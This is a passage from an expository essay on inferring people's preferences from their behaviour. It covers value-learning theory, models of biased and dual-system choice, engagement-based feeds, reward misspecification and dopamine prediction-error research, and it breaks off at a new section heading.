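Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the onlookers share assumptions they did not learn from behaviour alone. They call these assumptions normative because they concern which wants are likely and what counts as a mistake. One example is "People regret giving in to temptation more than they regret resisting it", if this means that the regret shows what they really wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann connect the need for such assumptions to David Hume's claim that a description of how things are cannot establish how they ought to be without a further premise.

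This reply is convincing as far as the theorem goes, but it makes the problem less alarming in practice, because an assumption that nearly everyone shares is a reasonable place to start even if no observation could prove it. However, people don't always share one. Armstrong and Mindermann cite Joan Miller's finding that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite an experiment in which Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people which choices between gambles were rational. People disagreed, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one answer. Agreement is probably strongest in familiar cases like the packet in the bin, and a machine that helped people in entirely new ways would often face unfamiliar ones.

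Practical methods for inferring what people want also rely on assumptions of this kind, usually about which mistakes a person is likely to make. Programmers may add such assumptions without noticing when they correct a system's "obvious" errors about what users want, because they are using their own judgement of what counts as a mistake.

### Asking her

If the smoker says she wants to quit, her words don't settle what she wants, because speaking is also behaviour and so part of her policy. On the greedy reading, she says "I want to quit" because saying it is rewarding, not because quitting would be. This is sometimes plausible, since she may be saying it to please her doctor.

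The same applies to feedback about someone else's actions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes, citing Armstrong and Mindermann, that demonstrations generally can't identify rewards robustly, and contrasts demonstrations with interactive feedback. Feedback may well be more informative, but pressing a button marked "better" is also behaviour, and it reveals a person's preference only if her ratings express what she wants.

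In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong (2020) describes an optimistic and a pessimistic view of how much reports could help. Someone would first give a computer a few labelled examples, such as "this is a bias" or "people often overlook options they have never seen". On the optimistic view, these would teach it roughly what a preference is. It could then make sense of psychology papers, novels and everything else people have written about what they want, and learn to recognize lies and exaggerations.

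On the pessimistic view, preferences and biases are too closely entangled for a few examples to separate them. Armstrong argues that the effect of irrelevant numbers on what people will pay is formally much like a matter of taste. Someone might pay more for chocolate because they have just seen a high number or because it tastes better, but only the first is a mistake. A computer that didn't already understand this difference would learn from a psychology paper only that its author had written those words. Neither view is established, and it would take experiments to find out which is closer to the truth.

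Sammy Martin, commenting on Armstrong's essay, suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. Suppose the smoker smokes on most evenings but, when shown a record of her week, approves only of the evenings when she didn't. If she has the same wants when she smokes and when she judges the record, the difference must come from different biases. Comparing the two could reduce the number of labelled examples a computer needs, but it depends on her wants staying the same while her biases change. If she gives her approval with her doctor watching, the difference may show only that she is embarrassed.

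### Looking at the procedure

Two people can behave identically while going through different internal steps, and the theorem concerns only what an observer can infer from their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice has a very strong hand, a full house of kings and tens, but Bob has been betting confidently. She calls, matching his bet so that they compare hands. She may want to win his money or to flatter him by letting him win. The reward functions for these two motives are exact opposites in this hand.

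They then write two programs that Alice might be following. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%, while the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 50%. Someone who could read her program would see whether she was trying to win or to lose. Watching her play other hands could also distinguish these two programs, but it couldn't rule out every other combination of planner and reward.

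The same approach works for the rat with the poisoned cheese. A robot rat could have a program that anyone can read and use the same numbers as before. With a stored value of 10, a planned value of −5 and a combined value of 1, it would press the lever.

The indifferent reading is hard to maintain given the program. The robot is not just following a list of actions, since changing the value of cheese from −5 to −20 would lower the total to −8 and the robot would stop pressing. The greedy reading, in which the robot gets a reward of 1 for whatever it does, also doesn't describe the program. The anti-greedy reading fails too, because the program takes the action with the higher total.

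Even these conclusions depend on what the numbers mean. If a programmer reversed the sign of every value, turning the −5 for cheese into 5, and told the robot to take the lower total, it would behave exactly as before. Similarly, Armstrong and Mindermann warn that reading Alice's program helps only if a variable labelled as her chance of winning really represents that chance, and the variables in a brain have no labels.

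Even if the labels are correct, the same code allows three interpretations of what the robot wants, each based on a different number. If the planned value of −5 represents what it wants, then pressing the lever is a mistake, and the stored value of 10 is part of a faulty planner. If the combined value of 1 does, the planner is working perfectly and the robot likes poison. If the stored value of 10 does, the robot likes pressing the lever for its own sake.

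Knowing the procedure helps a great deal, because choosing between three numbers is much easier than choosing between all possible reward functions. The ordinary idea of a want also helps, because people expect wants to guide many different actions and to change more slowly than beliefs. The 10 is a poor candidate because it applies only to the lever and changes with each press. But the people reading the program bring these expectations to it. A want may also not correspond to any single number in a mind, just as a folder on a computer doesn't correspond to any single transistor.

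One way to avoid choosing would be to find the part of the human mind that people use to understand each other and let a computer apply it. Armstrong considers this but points out that someone would first have to identify that part, which raises the same problem. On the pessimistic view, that part is as entangled with the rest of the mind as preferences are.

A software-level model of the smoker can therefore represent the lighter's stored value, the planned value of a cigarette and her wish to quit, and predict how each affects her evening. By hiding the lighter, her friend treats the wish to quit as what she wants and the stored value as an obstacle to it.

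## How well do models that allow for mistakes and inner conflict recover preferences?

Models that allow for mistakes and inner conflict can recover a person's preferences well if their assumptions about her mistakes are correct, but can go badly wrong otherwise. Researchers can't tell from behaviour alone which of her actions are mistakes, so each model has to start with an assumption about how wants lead to actions. Much of the evidence comes from simulated agents, whose preferences researchers know because they programmed them. With real people, researchers can only compare the preferences a model infers with what the person says or with how others interpret her choices.

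### Random noise and repeated mistakes

The usual model of imperfect choice is noisy rationality, in which the probability of choosing an option rises with the exponential of its value. This is the softmax formula, extended to any number of options:

P(option) = e^(β × value of option) / sum over all options of e^(β × value)

A person following this formula makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. When there are two options, an observer can run the formula backwards:

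value of smoking − value of not smoking = ln[P(smoking) / P(not smoking)] / β

Suppose the smoker wants to quit but smokes on nine evenings out of ten because she sees the lighter. If β is 1, the observer will calculate that smoking is worth ln 9, or about 2.2, more to her than not smoking. As with the rat and the poisoned cheese, more data of the same kind won't correct the error. The formula allows for mistakes, but it assumes that people choose the better of two options more than half the time, so the observer will conclude that she prefers whatever she does on most evenings.

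People seem to judge each other's preferences in a similar way. Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, combined the softmax formula with Bayes' rule:

P(preferences, given the choice) ∝ P(choice, given the preferences) × P(preferences)

If someone takes one sweet when four other kinds are on offer, that is strong evidence that she likes that kind. If she takes a bag of four different sweets over a bag of one, that is weak evidence that she likes any particular sweet in the bag, because almost anyone would take the bigger bag. Participants ranked 47 choices by how strongly each suggested a preference for one item, and the model's predictions agreed with their rankings. In another experiment, participants didn't expect other people to choose perfectly.

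### Donuts on the way to the vegetarian cafe

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) added two systematic kinds of mistake to noisy rationality, false belief and time inconsistency (making plans and later abandoning them). It modelled time inconsistency with hyperbolic discounting, which divides a reward by 1 + k × delay. If k is 1 and delays are in days, $100 now beats $110 tomorrow, which is worth only 110/2 = $55. But $110 in 31 days is worth 110/32 ≈ $3.44, which beats $100 in 30 days at 100/31 ≈ $3.23. Someone who discounts like this will plan to wait for the larger sum, then change her mind on day 30.

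In their main example, Alice sets off for a vegetarian cafe, passes a donut store on the way and eats there instead. For illustration, suppose a donut gives her 6 when she arrives and −4 one step later, while the vegetarian meal gives her nothing on arrival and 6 one step later. Without discounting, the donut is worth 2 and the meal 6. With k at 1, their values change as she walks:

| Where Alice is | Value of the donut | Value of the meal |
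|---|---|---|
| Five steps from the store, seven from the cafe | 6/6 − 4/7 ≈ 0.43 | 6/9 ≈ 0.67 |
| At the store, two steps from the cafe | 6/1 − 4/2 = 4 | 6/4 = 1.5 |

Alice is "naive", meaning she doesn't foresee this change. Beth has similar preferences but is "sophisticated". She knows she would give in at the store, so she takes a longer route that avoids it. If this adds two steps, the meal is still worth 6/11 ≈ 0.55 to her at the start, more than the donut.

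Given a route, the algorithm considers many combinations of preferences, beliefs, noise and discounting. It calculates how likely each combination would make the route, then uses Bayes' rule to infer how probable each combination is. Alice's route implies either that her choices are very noisy or that she is naive. If she is naive, she must value the meal more than the donut, since she set off for the cafe, but not by enough to resist the donut. If Beth's route passes a closed noodle shop, she may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed.

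Evans and colleagues then showed 50 people three episodes in which someone ate at the donut store twice and at the cafe once, after a detour. Of these 50 judges, 54% said the person preferred the cafe. The algorithm gave that preference a probability of 0.59, while a version without time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts and treated the detour as noise. The human result is weak support for the algorithm, because the judges may have been evenly split. The researchers report a margin of error of 7 percentage points, and the usual formula for 50 yes-or-no answers gives about 14.

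In another experiment, 120 people rated explanations of Alice's or Beth's route, and the highest-rated explanations were that she gave in to temptation or avoided it. But the raters had already seen two episodes suggesting that she preferred the cafe. Without that background, people more often mentioned false beliefs or simple preferences, which were also among the algorithm's explanations. These results suggest that the algorithm is built on some of the same assumptions about mistakes that people make. They can't show that the assumptions are correct, because Alice and Beth are invented. Evans and colleagues also call for a better standard than human judgement.

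### Later work on biased agents

Researchers have since extended this approach to other mistakes, and *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) describes several examples. Siddharth Reddy and colleagues inferred people's false beliefs about how their actions affect the world, which made the inferred rewards more accurate. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases from their behaviour on a set of similar tasks, and concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge of the biases.

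A bias can even help an observer who knows what it is. Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan report in *Human irrationality* (2021) that irrational behaviour sometimes reveals more about rewards than rational behaviour does. Alice's route shows how. If she had walked straight to the cafe, an observer would learn only that she preferred it to the donut store. Because she gave in on the way, the observer also learns that she didn't prefer it by much.

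The same researchers found that assuming everyone is noisily rational made inferred preferences far less accurate than the biases themselves did. For example, a short-sighted agent may go to a small reward nearby because it doesn't look far enough ahead to notice a large one. An observer who assumes it considered both will infer that the small reward is nearly as good as the large one.

### A fast system and a deliberate one

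Time inconsistency can also come from a conflict between two systems. Some economists and psychologists describe choices as jointly produced by a fast, automatic system and a slow, deliberate one. This division is looser than the one between stored values and planning, since the fast system in these models may simply have different preferences from the slow one.

Peysakhovich (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, gives the fast system a reward function r₁ and the deliberate system another, r₂. The deliberate system chooses, but resisting what the fast system wants is costly:

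value of an action = r₂(action) − ψ × [r₁(fast system's favourite action) − r₁(action)]

The number ψ measures how hard self-control is. Suppose someone on a diet can have a donut or a kale smoothie. The fast system assigns the donut a value of 1 and the kale 0, while the deliberate system assigns them −1 and 1. Overall, the donut is then worth −1 and the kale 1 − ψ, so she chooses the kale if ψ is below 2.

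She might choose differently for tomorrow. If the fast system multiplies tomorrow's rewards by 0.6 and the deliberate system by 0.99, the kale is worth 0.99 − 0.6ψ and the donut −0.99. She chooses kale for tomorrow if ψ is below 3.3. If her ψ is 3, she will eat a donut today and order kale for tomorrow.

Peysakhovich simulated agents like this walking around a grid with a donut and a kale smoothie on it. Agents that started next to the donut ate it, while others detoured around it to reach the smoothie. He applied inverse reinforcement learning, which works back from behaviour to the rewards that would explain it. The version that assumed a single rational system inferred that the agents liked donuts, even though it was given 50 paths and the true discount rates. A machine relying on this inference might offer an agent a donut when the agent's deliberate system would rather have nothing.

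The two-system version recovered both sets of rewards when its assumptions were correct, but its results were mixed when they were slightly wrong. An agent's fast system could expect either to get its way in future or to meet continued resistance from the deliberate system. Wrongly assuming that it expected resistance still gave the right order of preferences, but wrongly assuming that it expected to get its way gave wrong answers, as the rational version had.

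Peysakhovich assumes that the deliberate system's rewards are what the person truly wants. His model would fit the behaviour equally well if he had assumed this of the other system instead. His assumption seems reasonable for the smoker if she has good reasons for quitting, but less so if she has only absorbed her doctor's disapproval.

### Finding the best option among rarely chosen ones

Economists have also tried to separate the two systems using choices alone. Masatlioglu and Vu (2025), in *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking*, assume that the deliberate system makes the choice with probability d and always picks the best available option. Otherwise the fast system picks at random, in proportion to a weight w that reflects how attractive or noticeable each option is:

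P(x) = (1 − d) × w(x) / total weight of available options + d × (1 if x is the best option, 0 if not)

To apply their numerical example to the smoker, suppose that after dinner she can go for a walk, smoke, have a drink or watch television, and that on reflection she ranks them in that order. But d is only 0.2, the walk has a weight of 0.1 and each of the other options has a weight of 0.3.

| Available options | Probability of walking | Probability of smoking |
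|---|---|---|
| Walk, smoke | 0.8 × 0.1/0.4 + 0.2 = 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Walk, smoke, drink | 0.8 × 0.1/0.7 + 0.2 ≈ 0.31 | 0.34 |
| All four | 0.8 × 0.1/1 + 0.2 = 0.28 | 0.24 |

She chooses the walk least often from every set of two or three options that includes it. An observer who counted her choices would conclude that she likes the walk least, although she thinks it is the best option.

The observer can correct this by checking how the odds change when another option is added. Adding a drink raises the odds of walking rather than smoking from 0.67 to 0.92, because the drink displaces only choices made by the fast system. If the fast system made every choice, the odds would not change. Masatlioglu and Vu proved that if their model is correct, choices from every set of two or three options are enough to identify the ranking, d and the weights.

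The model predicts other patterns that noisy rationality rules out. The smoker will walk on at least 20% of evenings however many inferior options become available, whereas with softmax the probability of walking would shrink towards zero. The model also allows choices that don't form a consistent order. With suitable weights, a person can choose x over y half the time and y over z 55% of the time, but x over z only 44% of the time.

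Masatlioglu and Vu note that the formula also describes someone who follows a recommended ranking with probability d and otherwise ignores it. So the ranking an observer recovers from the smoker's choices could be her doctor's rather than her own.

Masatlioglu and Vu tested the model on data from 88 people who chose between payments such as 7 guilders in one week and 10 guilders in seven weeks. It fitted much better than noisy rationality, with an adjusted R² of 0.95 compared with 0.45. But this is not strong evidence of two systems inside each person, because the figures pooled everyone's answers and the mixture could reflect differences between people. The data also contained only choices between two options, so they couldn't use their three-option test and supplied the ranking themselves. Their ranking put the smallest and earliest payment first, which made the deliberate system the impatient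 one, whereas in Peysakhovich's model it is the patient one.

### When more engagement means less satisfaction

Social media companies face the same problem on a larger scale, since they choose what to show users mainly by predicting what users will click on or watch. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing a guest finish it. The guest may have hoped the host would take the bowl away.

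In their model, someone scrolls through a feed one item at a time. After each item, her deliberate system wants another with probability q. Once it has had enough, it would like to leave, but each item hooks the fast system with probability p and keeps her there. An item is worth v on average while she is still interested and nothing afterwards. The time it takes is always worth W, because she could be doing something else. On average:

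items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

satisfaction = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The deliberate system also decides whether to open the feed, and won't open it if it expects negative satisfaction. The following figures are for v = 2 and W = 1.

| Feed | q | p | Items viewed | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds her interest for longer | 8/9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Harder to put down | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
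| Harder still to put down | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

A company that sees sessions grow from five items to nine can't tell from their length whether users are happier. If it keeps making the feed harder to put down, sessions lengthen until users abruptly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that when nothing else about the feed changes, the version with the longest sessions gives the user no satisfaction. But content that is harder to put down may also be more enjoyable, in which case engagement and satisfaction can rise together up to a point.

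The model shows that engagement can mislead even a company that only wants to please its users, but not how often this happens. Milli, Carroll and colleagues provide field evidence in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the users about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see more like it.

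In earlier experiments at Twitter, people spent more time on the site with the engagement-based feed, so their behaviour seems to favour it. But the users in this study did not prefer the political tweets it selected. Its tweets expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger than the latest tweets, and 0.24 standard deviations more hostility towards the user's political opponents. In an exploratory analysis, Milli and colleagues ranked the collected tweets by what users said they wanted. This ranking reduced anger and hostility, but may have favoured tweets that users already agreed with.

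The comparison with the latest tweets is useful because it accounts for whom users chose to follow. It still doesn't show that users' answers reflect what they want better than their clicks do, since some users may have been embarrassed to say that they enjoy angry tweets.

### What response times add

Even random noise can mislead an observer if it is lopsided. Suppose the smoker chooses between a cigarette and nicotine gum ten times. On six occasions the cigarette seems better by 1, and on four the gum seems better by 3. She chooses the cigarette more often, although on average the gum seems better by 0.6. The softmax formula rules this out by assuming a particular pattern of noise, but choices alone can't confirm that assumption.

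Carlos Alós-Ferrer, Ernst Fehr and Nick Netzer show in *Time Will Tell* (2018) that response times can replace this assumption. People tend to choose faster when one option seems much better than the other. If the smoker takes half a second when the difference is 3 and one second when it is 1, she will always choose gum faster than she chooses the cigarette. These times give the observer reason not to conclude that she prefers cigarettes just because she chooses them more often.

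The observer can safely draw that conclusion if she chose the cigarette at least as often as the gum within every time limit. Faster choices mean larger differences, so large differences in favour of the cigarette are then at least as common as equally large ones in favour of the gum, and the average difference can't favour the gum. The observer needs to know only that larger differences produce faster choices, not how much faster.

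Response times can also reveal preferences between options someone has never compared, provided the noise is symmetric. If the smoker quickly chooses a cigarette over gum but slowly chooses a nicotine patch over gum, she probably prefers the cigarette to the patch.

This method accounts for noise but not habit. If seeing the lighter makes her light a cigarette at once, her speed will count as evidence of a strong preference for smoking. Looking up a stored value is also faster than planning, so a quick choice may reflect which process she used rather than how much better the option seemed to her.

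### When the assumed model is slightly wrong

No model of human mistakes will ever be perfect, so it matters how much a small error in the model distorts the inferred rewards. Hong and colleagues proved one encouraging result and one discouraging one, which concerns continuous actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any set of observed actions, there could be a person who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes but whose true rewards are very different from the inferred ones. The squared error in the inferred rewards can be more than half the largest possible. However, the proof gives this person odd tendencies at exactly the actions in the data, and Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely.

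The encouraging result sets a limit on the average error:

expected squared error in rewards ≤ (2/c) × difference between true and assumed behaviour

The difference in behaviour is an average over the situations the person encounters, and c measures how sharply her behaviour distinguishes between possible rewards. The limit applies only if behaviour responds to rewards in a regular way, which roughly means that making chocolate more rewarding never causes someone who already prefers it to switch to vanilla.

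This guarantee can still be loose. If the model is wrong only about the person's discount rate, the proven limit on the difference in behaviour is proportional to:

|γ₁ − γ₂| / [(1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂)]

Here γ₁ is the true discount factor and γ₂ is the assumed one. The expression is about 0.17 when they are 0.50 and 0.54, but 80 when they are 0.95 and 0.99, even though the gap is the same. The guarantee is therefore much weaker for people who care about the distant future.

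Hong and colleagues also tested the idea with ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. Players often misjudged gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, which could mislead an observer about where they were trying to land. Inference improved steadily as the researchers mixed more of the players' actual behaviour into the assumed model. This is promising, but adding the behaviour the model was meant to explain moves it directly towards the truth, and a psychologist with a new theory of human mistakes can't be sure of doing the same.

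Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate are more pessimistic. Their first paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), examines which wrong assumptions each common model of behaviour can tolerate, but it only classifies two reward functions as equivalent or not. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) measures how far apart the reward functions are. Inference recovers the correct ranking of policies if the noisy-rationality model is exactly right, but they conclude that very mild errors in the model of behaviour can lead to very large errors in the inferred rewards.

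Skalse and Abate also object to measuring error by the numerical difference between rewards, as Hong and colleagues do. Rewards of 1 and 100 for not smoking are far apart but both favour quitting, while rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 are close together but favour opposite choices. Skalse and Abate instead use a distance that is zero only when two reward functions rank every policy in the same order.

A small error in the assumed discount rate can lead an observer to infer the wrong preference. Suppose a cigarette gives a smoker 10 units of pleasure now and causes 10.5 units of harm later, and she multiplies later harm by 0.9 when deciding. Smoking seems worth 10 − 0.9 × 10.5 = 0.55 to her, so with β at 1 she smokes on about 63% of evenings. An observer knows the pleasure is 10 but assumes she multiplies later harm by 0.95. To explain the same 63%, the observer has to infer that the harm is (10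 − 0.55)/0.95 ≈ 9.95, which is less than the pleasure, although the actual harm is greater.

This is a small error by Hong and colleagues' measure, because 9.95 is close to 10.5. But it reverses the answer to whether smoking is good for her overall. The friend who relied on it would leave her only 0.5 worse off each evening, since the two options are nearly equal. Skalse and Abate's conclusion is more worrying because it isn't limited to close cases like this one.

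### Predicting choices without identifying wants

Another approach is to learn human behaviour directly from data, without specifying people's mistakes in advance. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) present what they call a foundation model of human cognition. They further trained Llama 3.1 70B, a large language model, on Psych-101, a collection of data from psychology experiments. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) criticises the project but acknowledges that Centaur predicts human behaviour remarkably well on a set of tests.

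Binz and colleagues consider it a candidate for a unified theory of cognition. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that it is a model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanisms of thought. The same system could probably learn to predict almost any data with regular patterns, including data that no human produced.

This objection is particularly serious when inferring preferences. Centaur predicts what people will do but doesn't separate what they want from their mistakes, so the smoker's friend couldn't use even a perfect version to decide whether to hide the lighter. Such a model could still help by showing how much predictable behaviour a simpler model misses, as the neural networks did for models of reward learning. A researcher could then look for the missing habit or bias and add it explicitly to the simpler model.

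## What has dopamine research shown about reward and value?

Many dopamine neurons in the midbrain signal something close to the reward prediction error, and switching these neurons on or off changes what animals learn. This research hasn't shown that dopamine records what an animal wants. Some dopamine signals have little to do with reward, and researchers disagree about how to interpret even the best-known one. For someone modelling preferences without modelling the brain, the findings are most useful when they point to a variable the model lacks, such as the time between rewards.

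### Juice, a light and a missing reward

*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) compared recordings of monkeys' dopamine neurons to temporal difference learning, the method behind the update rule for the smoker's lighter. In one task, a monkey received a drop of fruit juice for touching a lever after a small light came on. At first, most of its dopamine neurons fired a short burst just after the juice arrived. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, their firing fell below its usual rate when the juice should have arrived.

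The prediction error behaves the same way. Suppose the juice is worth 1, γ is 1, and the monkey can't tell when the light will come on, so the value just before the light is 0.

| Case | Error at the light | Error when juice is due |
|---|---|---|
| Before training, juice arrives | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 |
| After training, juice arrives | 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 |
| After training, no juice | 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 |

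A neuron can't fire at a negative rate, so its usual rate stands for an error of 0, and a pause stands for a negative error. When juice came half a second early or late, the neurons again fired a burst after it. To reproduce this, Schultz and colleagues gave their simulated learner a separate prediction for each moment after the light, although they acknowledged that almost nothing was known about how the brain tracks such intervals.

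These recordings make it more plausible that the brain uses something like the update rule that computer scientists had based partly on animal behaviour, but they give a modeller no reason to change that rule. They also leave open what the reward term should measure. *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility* describes a test with two gambles, both averaging 0.65 ml of liquid. One gave 0.5 or 0.8 ml and the other 0.1 or 1.2 ml. A simulated learner trained on the neurons' responses valued the second gamble more, which matched the utilities that the researchers had estimated from the animal's choices. A modeller should therefore use the animal's utility for a drink as the reward, rather than the drink's volume. But the researchers used the choices as the standard and checked the neural responses against it.

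### Switching the neurons on and off

Recordings can't show whether the bursts cause learning. Researchers test this with optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons sensitive to light so that a laser can switch them on or off. In 2009 Tsai and colleagues reported that bursts of firing in dopamine neurons are enough to produce conditioning. In 2016 Chang and colleagues reported that briefly silencing dopamine neurons has the same effect as a negative prediction error.

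A more specific test uses an effect called blocking. Suppose a rat has learned that a light predicts food worth 1. If a sound is then added to the light, the rat learns nothing about the sound, because it already expects the food and the error is 1 − 1 = 0. If dopamine carries the error, an artificial burst of dopamine when the food arrives should make the rat learn about the sound, and Steinberg and colleagues found in 2013 that it did.

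It is less clear what the rat learns from the burst. It might store a value for the sound, or it might learn that food follows the sound and could then use that knowledge to plan. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* reports three experiments in which researchers switched on dopamine neurons while rats learned about cues, with and without rewards. The rats associated the cues with whatever came next, even if that was another neutral cue, but the cues did not gain value.

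Gardner, Schoenbaum and Gershman (2018), in *Rethinking dopamine as generalized prediction error*, proposed a theory in which dopamine signals errors in predicting sensory events as well as rewards. Recordings by Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, are consistent with this theory. Their rats learned that two neutral cues went together before either was paired with reward, and dopamine release already tracked errors in predicting these cues.

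A model that includes planning already needs a way to learn which events follow which, so these results don't require a new variable. But they mean a modeller can't use a dopamine response as proof that an animal is relying on stored values, because the same response might be training the animal's knowledge of the world.

### Evidence from people

In 2006 Pessiglione and colleagues gave some people L-DOPA, which raises dopamine levels, and others haloperidol, which blocks dopamine receptors. Those on L-DOPA chose the option most likely to win them money more often than those on haloperidol. In 2009 Zaghloul and colleagues recorded from neurons in the substantia nigra, a midbrain area rich in dopamine neurons, while patients with Parkinson's disease played a learning game during brain surgery. The neurons fired more after unexpected wins than after unexpected losses, but showed no such difference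 when the patients expected the result.

Brain scans can also measure dopamine release with a radioactive tracer. *Reward, motivation and brain imaging in human healthy participants* describes one study in which dopamine release correlated with activity in reward areas while people played for money, and another in which it was linked to performance on a learning task. These correlations fit the prediction-error account but are only a weak test of it, because other theories also predict that dopamine rises when people work for rewards.

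Drug studies have a different weakness, because a drug can change choices without changing what people have learned. Suppose someone has learned that one option is better by 0.5. With β at 1, the softmax formula gives her a 62% chance of choosing it. A drug could raise that to 73% either by doubling the learned difference to 1 or by leaving the difference alone and doubling β to 2. According to *Dopamine, reward learning, and active inference*, loss of dopamine mainly impairs performance rather than learning. *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* (2026) likewise argues that dopamine affects responses directly. A modeller fitting data from a drug study should therefore let the drug affect learning and choice separately. Giving the drug only after people have finished learning can help separate the two effects.

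### Dopamine as a signal of what causes reward

The most direct challenge to the prediction-error account comes from Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*. They propose that animals learn by looking back from a reward to what came before it. Suppose a mouse hears ten tones, each followed by sugar water, and also gets ten drops without a tone. Looking forward, all ten tones led to a drop. Looking back, a tone came before only half of the 20 drops. Their algorithm learns the backward association, compares it with chance, and converts it into a forward prediction with Bayes' rule:

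drops per tone = share of drops preceded by a tone × number of drops / number of tones = 0.5 × 20 / 10 = 1

On this account, dopamine signals that an event is important enough for the animal to learn its cause. The two theories make the same predictions in most standard experiments, so Jeong and colleagues designed eleven tests in which the predictions differ. They measured dopamine release in the mouse nucleus accumbens, the area with the strongest evidence for prediction errors. The table gives five of the tests.

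| Test | Dopamine response expected from prediction errors | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Give untrained mice sugar water at random times | Shrinks as the mice come to expect it | Grew |
| Compare drops after short and long waits | Smaller after a long wait | Larger after a long wait |
| Extend the delay between tone and drop from 3 to 9 seconds | Response to the tone shrinks | No significant change |
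| Stop giving drops after the tone | Response to the tone disappears as mice stop licking in anticipation | Persisted well after they stopped |
| Suppress dopamine between the second of two cues and the drop | Mice don't learn, and the first cue gets a negative response | Every mouse learned, and the first cue got a positive response |

These results are strong evidence against the usual versions of the prediction-error model. They don't rule out every version, because the model's predictions depend on how the animal divides time into situations, which no one knows. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge this but object that the model can't be falsified if its proponents can assume any division.

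The dispute has since centred on free rewards given between tones. These rewards reduce the mice's dopamine response to the tone, although a reward still follows every tone. A model that covers only the time between tone and reward can't explain this. If the model also assigns a value to waiting between tones, and free rewards raise that value from 0 to 0.4, the prediction error at the tone falls from 1 to 0.6. Burrell, Murthy and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal difference learning models explain behavior and dopamine during contingency degradation*, argue that prediction-error models can account for both licking and dopamine in such experiments.

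The same group, in a paper led by Lechen Qian, found that free drops weaken the response more than extra drops that have their own cue. The backward-looking theory has trouble explaining this difference, because the original cue precedes a smaller share of the drops in both cases. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) replies that mice may treat the two cues as alike, so that some cue still precedes every drop. That is possible, but it gives the backward-looking theory some of the flexibility its supporters criticise in the other theory.

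A modeller can use these results without settling what dopamine represents. The dopamine response persists after rewards stop, which is a good reason to store an old association separately from the current tendency to act on it. A model with only one number for both, which falls to zero when the mouse stops licking, would have to relearn the association from scratch if the rewards returned.

### The time between rewards

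In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) found that the learning rate, α, which most models treat as a constant, depends on the time between rewards. They trained mice to associate a tone with sugar water, leaving about one minute between trials for some and ten minutes for others. The one-minute group learned after an average of 94 trials and the ten-minute group after only 8.8, so both needed about an hour and a half of training. The dopamine response to the tone appeared after 36 trials in the one-minute group and 3.6 in the ten-minute group.

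The pattern was the same with gaps of 30 and 300 seconds, and when a tone predicted a shock. In another experiment, described by PsyPost's *Neuroscientists just upended our understanding of Pavlovian learning*, a tone came every minute but sugar water followed only 10% to 50% of the time. The mice then needed far fewer rewards to learn, which suggests that the gap between rewards matters and not the gap between tones. For a modeller, the simplest change is:

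α = k × average time between rewards

Here k is a constant, and α can't exceed 1. The licking alone would have justified this change, but the dopamine measurements also show that the brain's response to the tone develops on the same schedule. If the rule also holds for people, an occasional smoker would learn much more from one cigarette than someone who smokes twenty a day, and a model with a fixed learning rate would be wrong about how much at least one of them learns.

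Burke and colleagues explain the rule with the backward-looking theory, but learning from errors may also be compatible with the rule. Samuel Gershman has proposed that animals estimate how often rewards come per unit of time, as theories of timing hold, and correct these estimates using errors. Suppose drops come 20 times a minute during a tone and once a minute otherwise. If everything happened ten times more slowly, the rates would be 2 and 0.1, but the tone would still multiply the rate by 20. An animal that responds to this ratio will behave similarly on fast and slow schedules. Hamou, Gershman and Reddy also try to combine the two approaches in *Reconciling time and prediction error theories of associative learning* (2025). If they succeed, a modeller could keep the prediction error and change only what the animal is assumed to predict.

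### A spread of predictions

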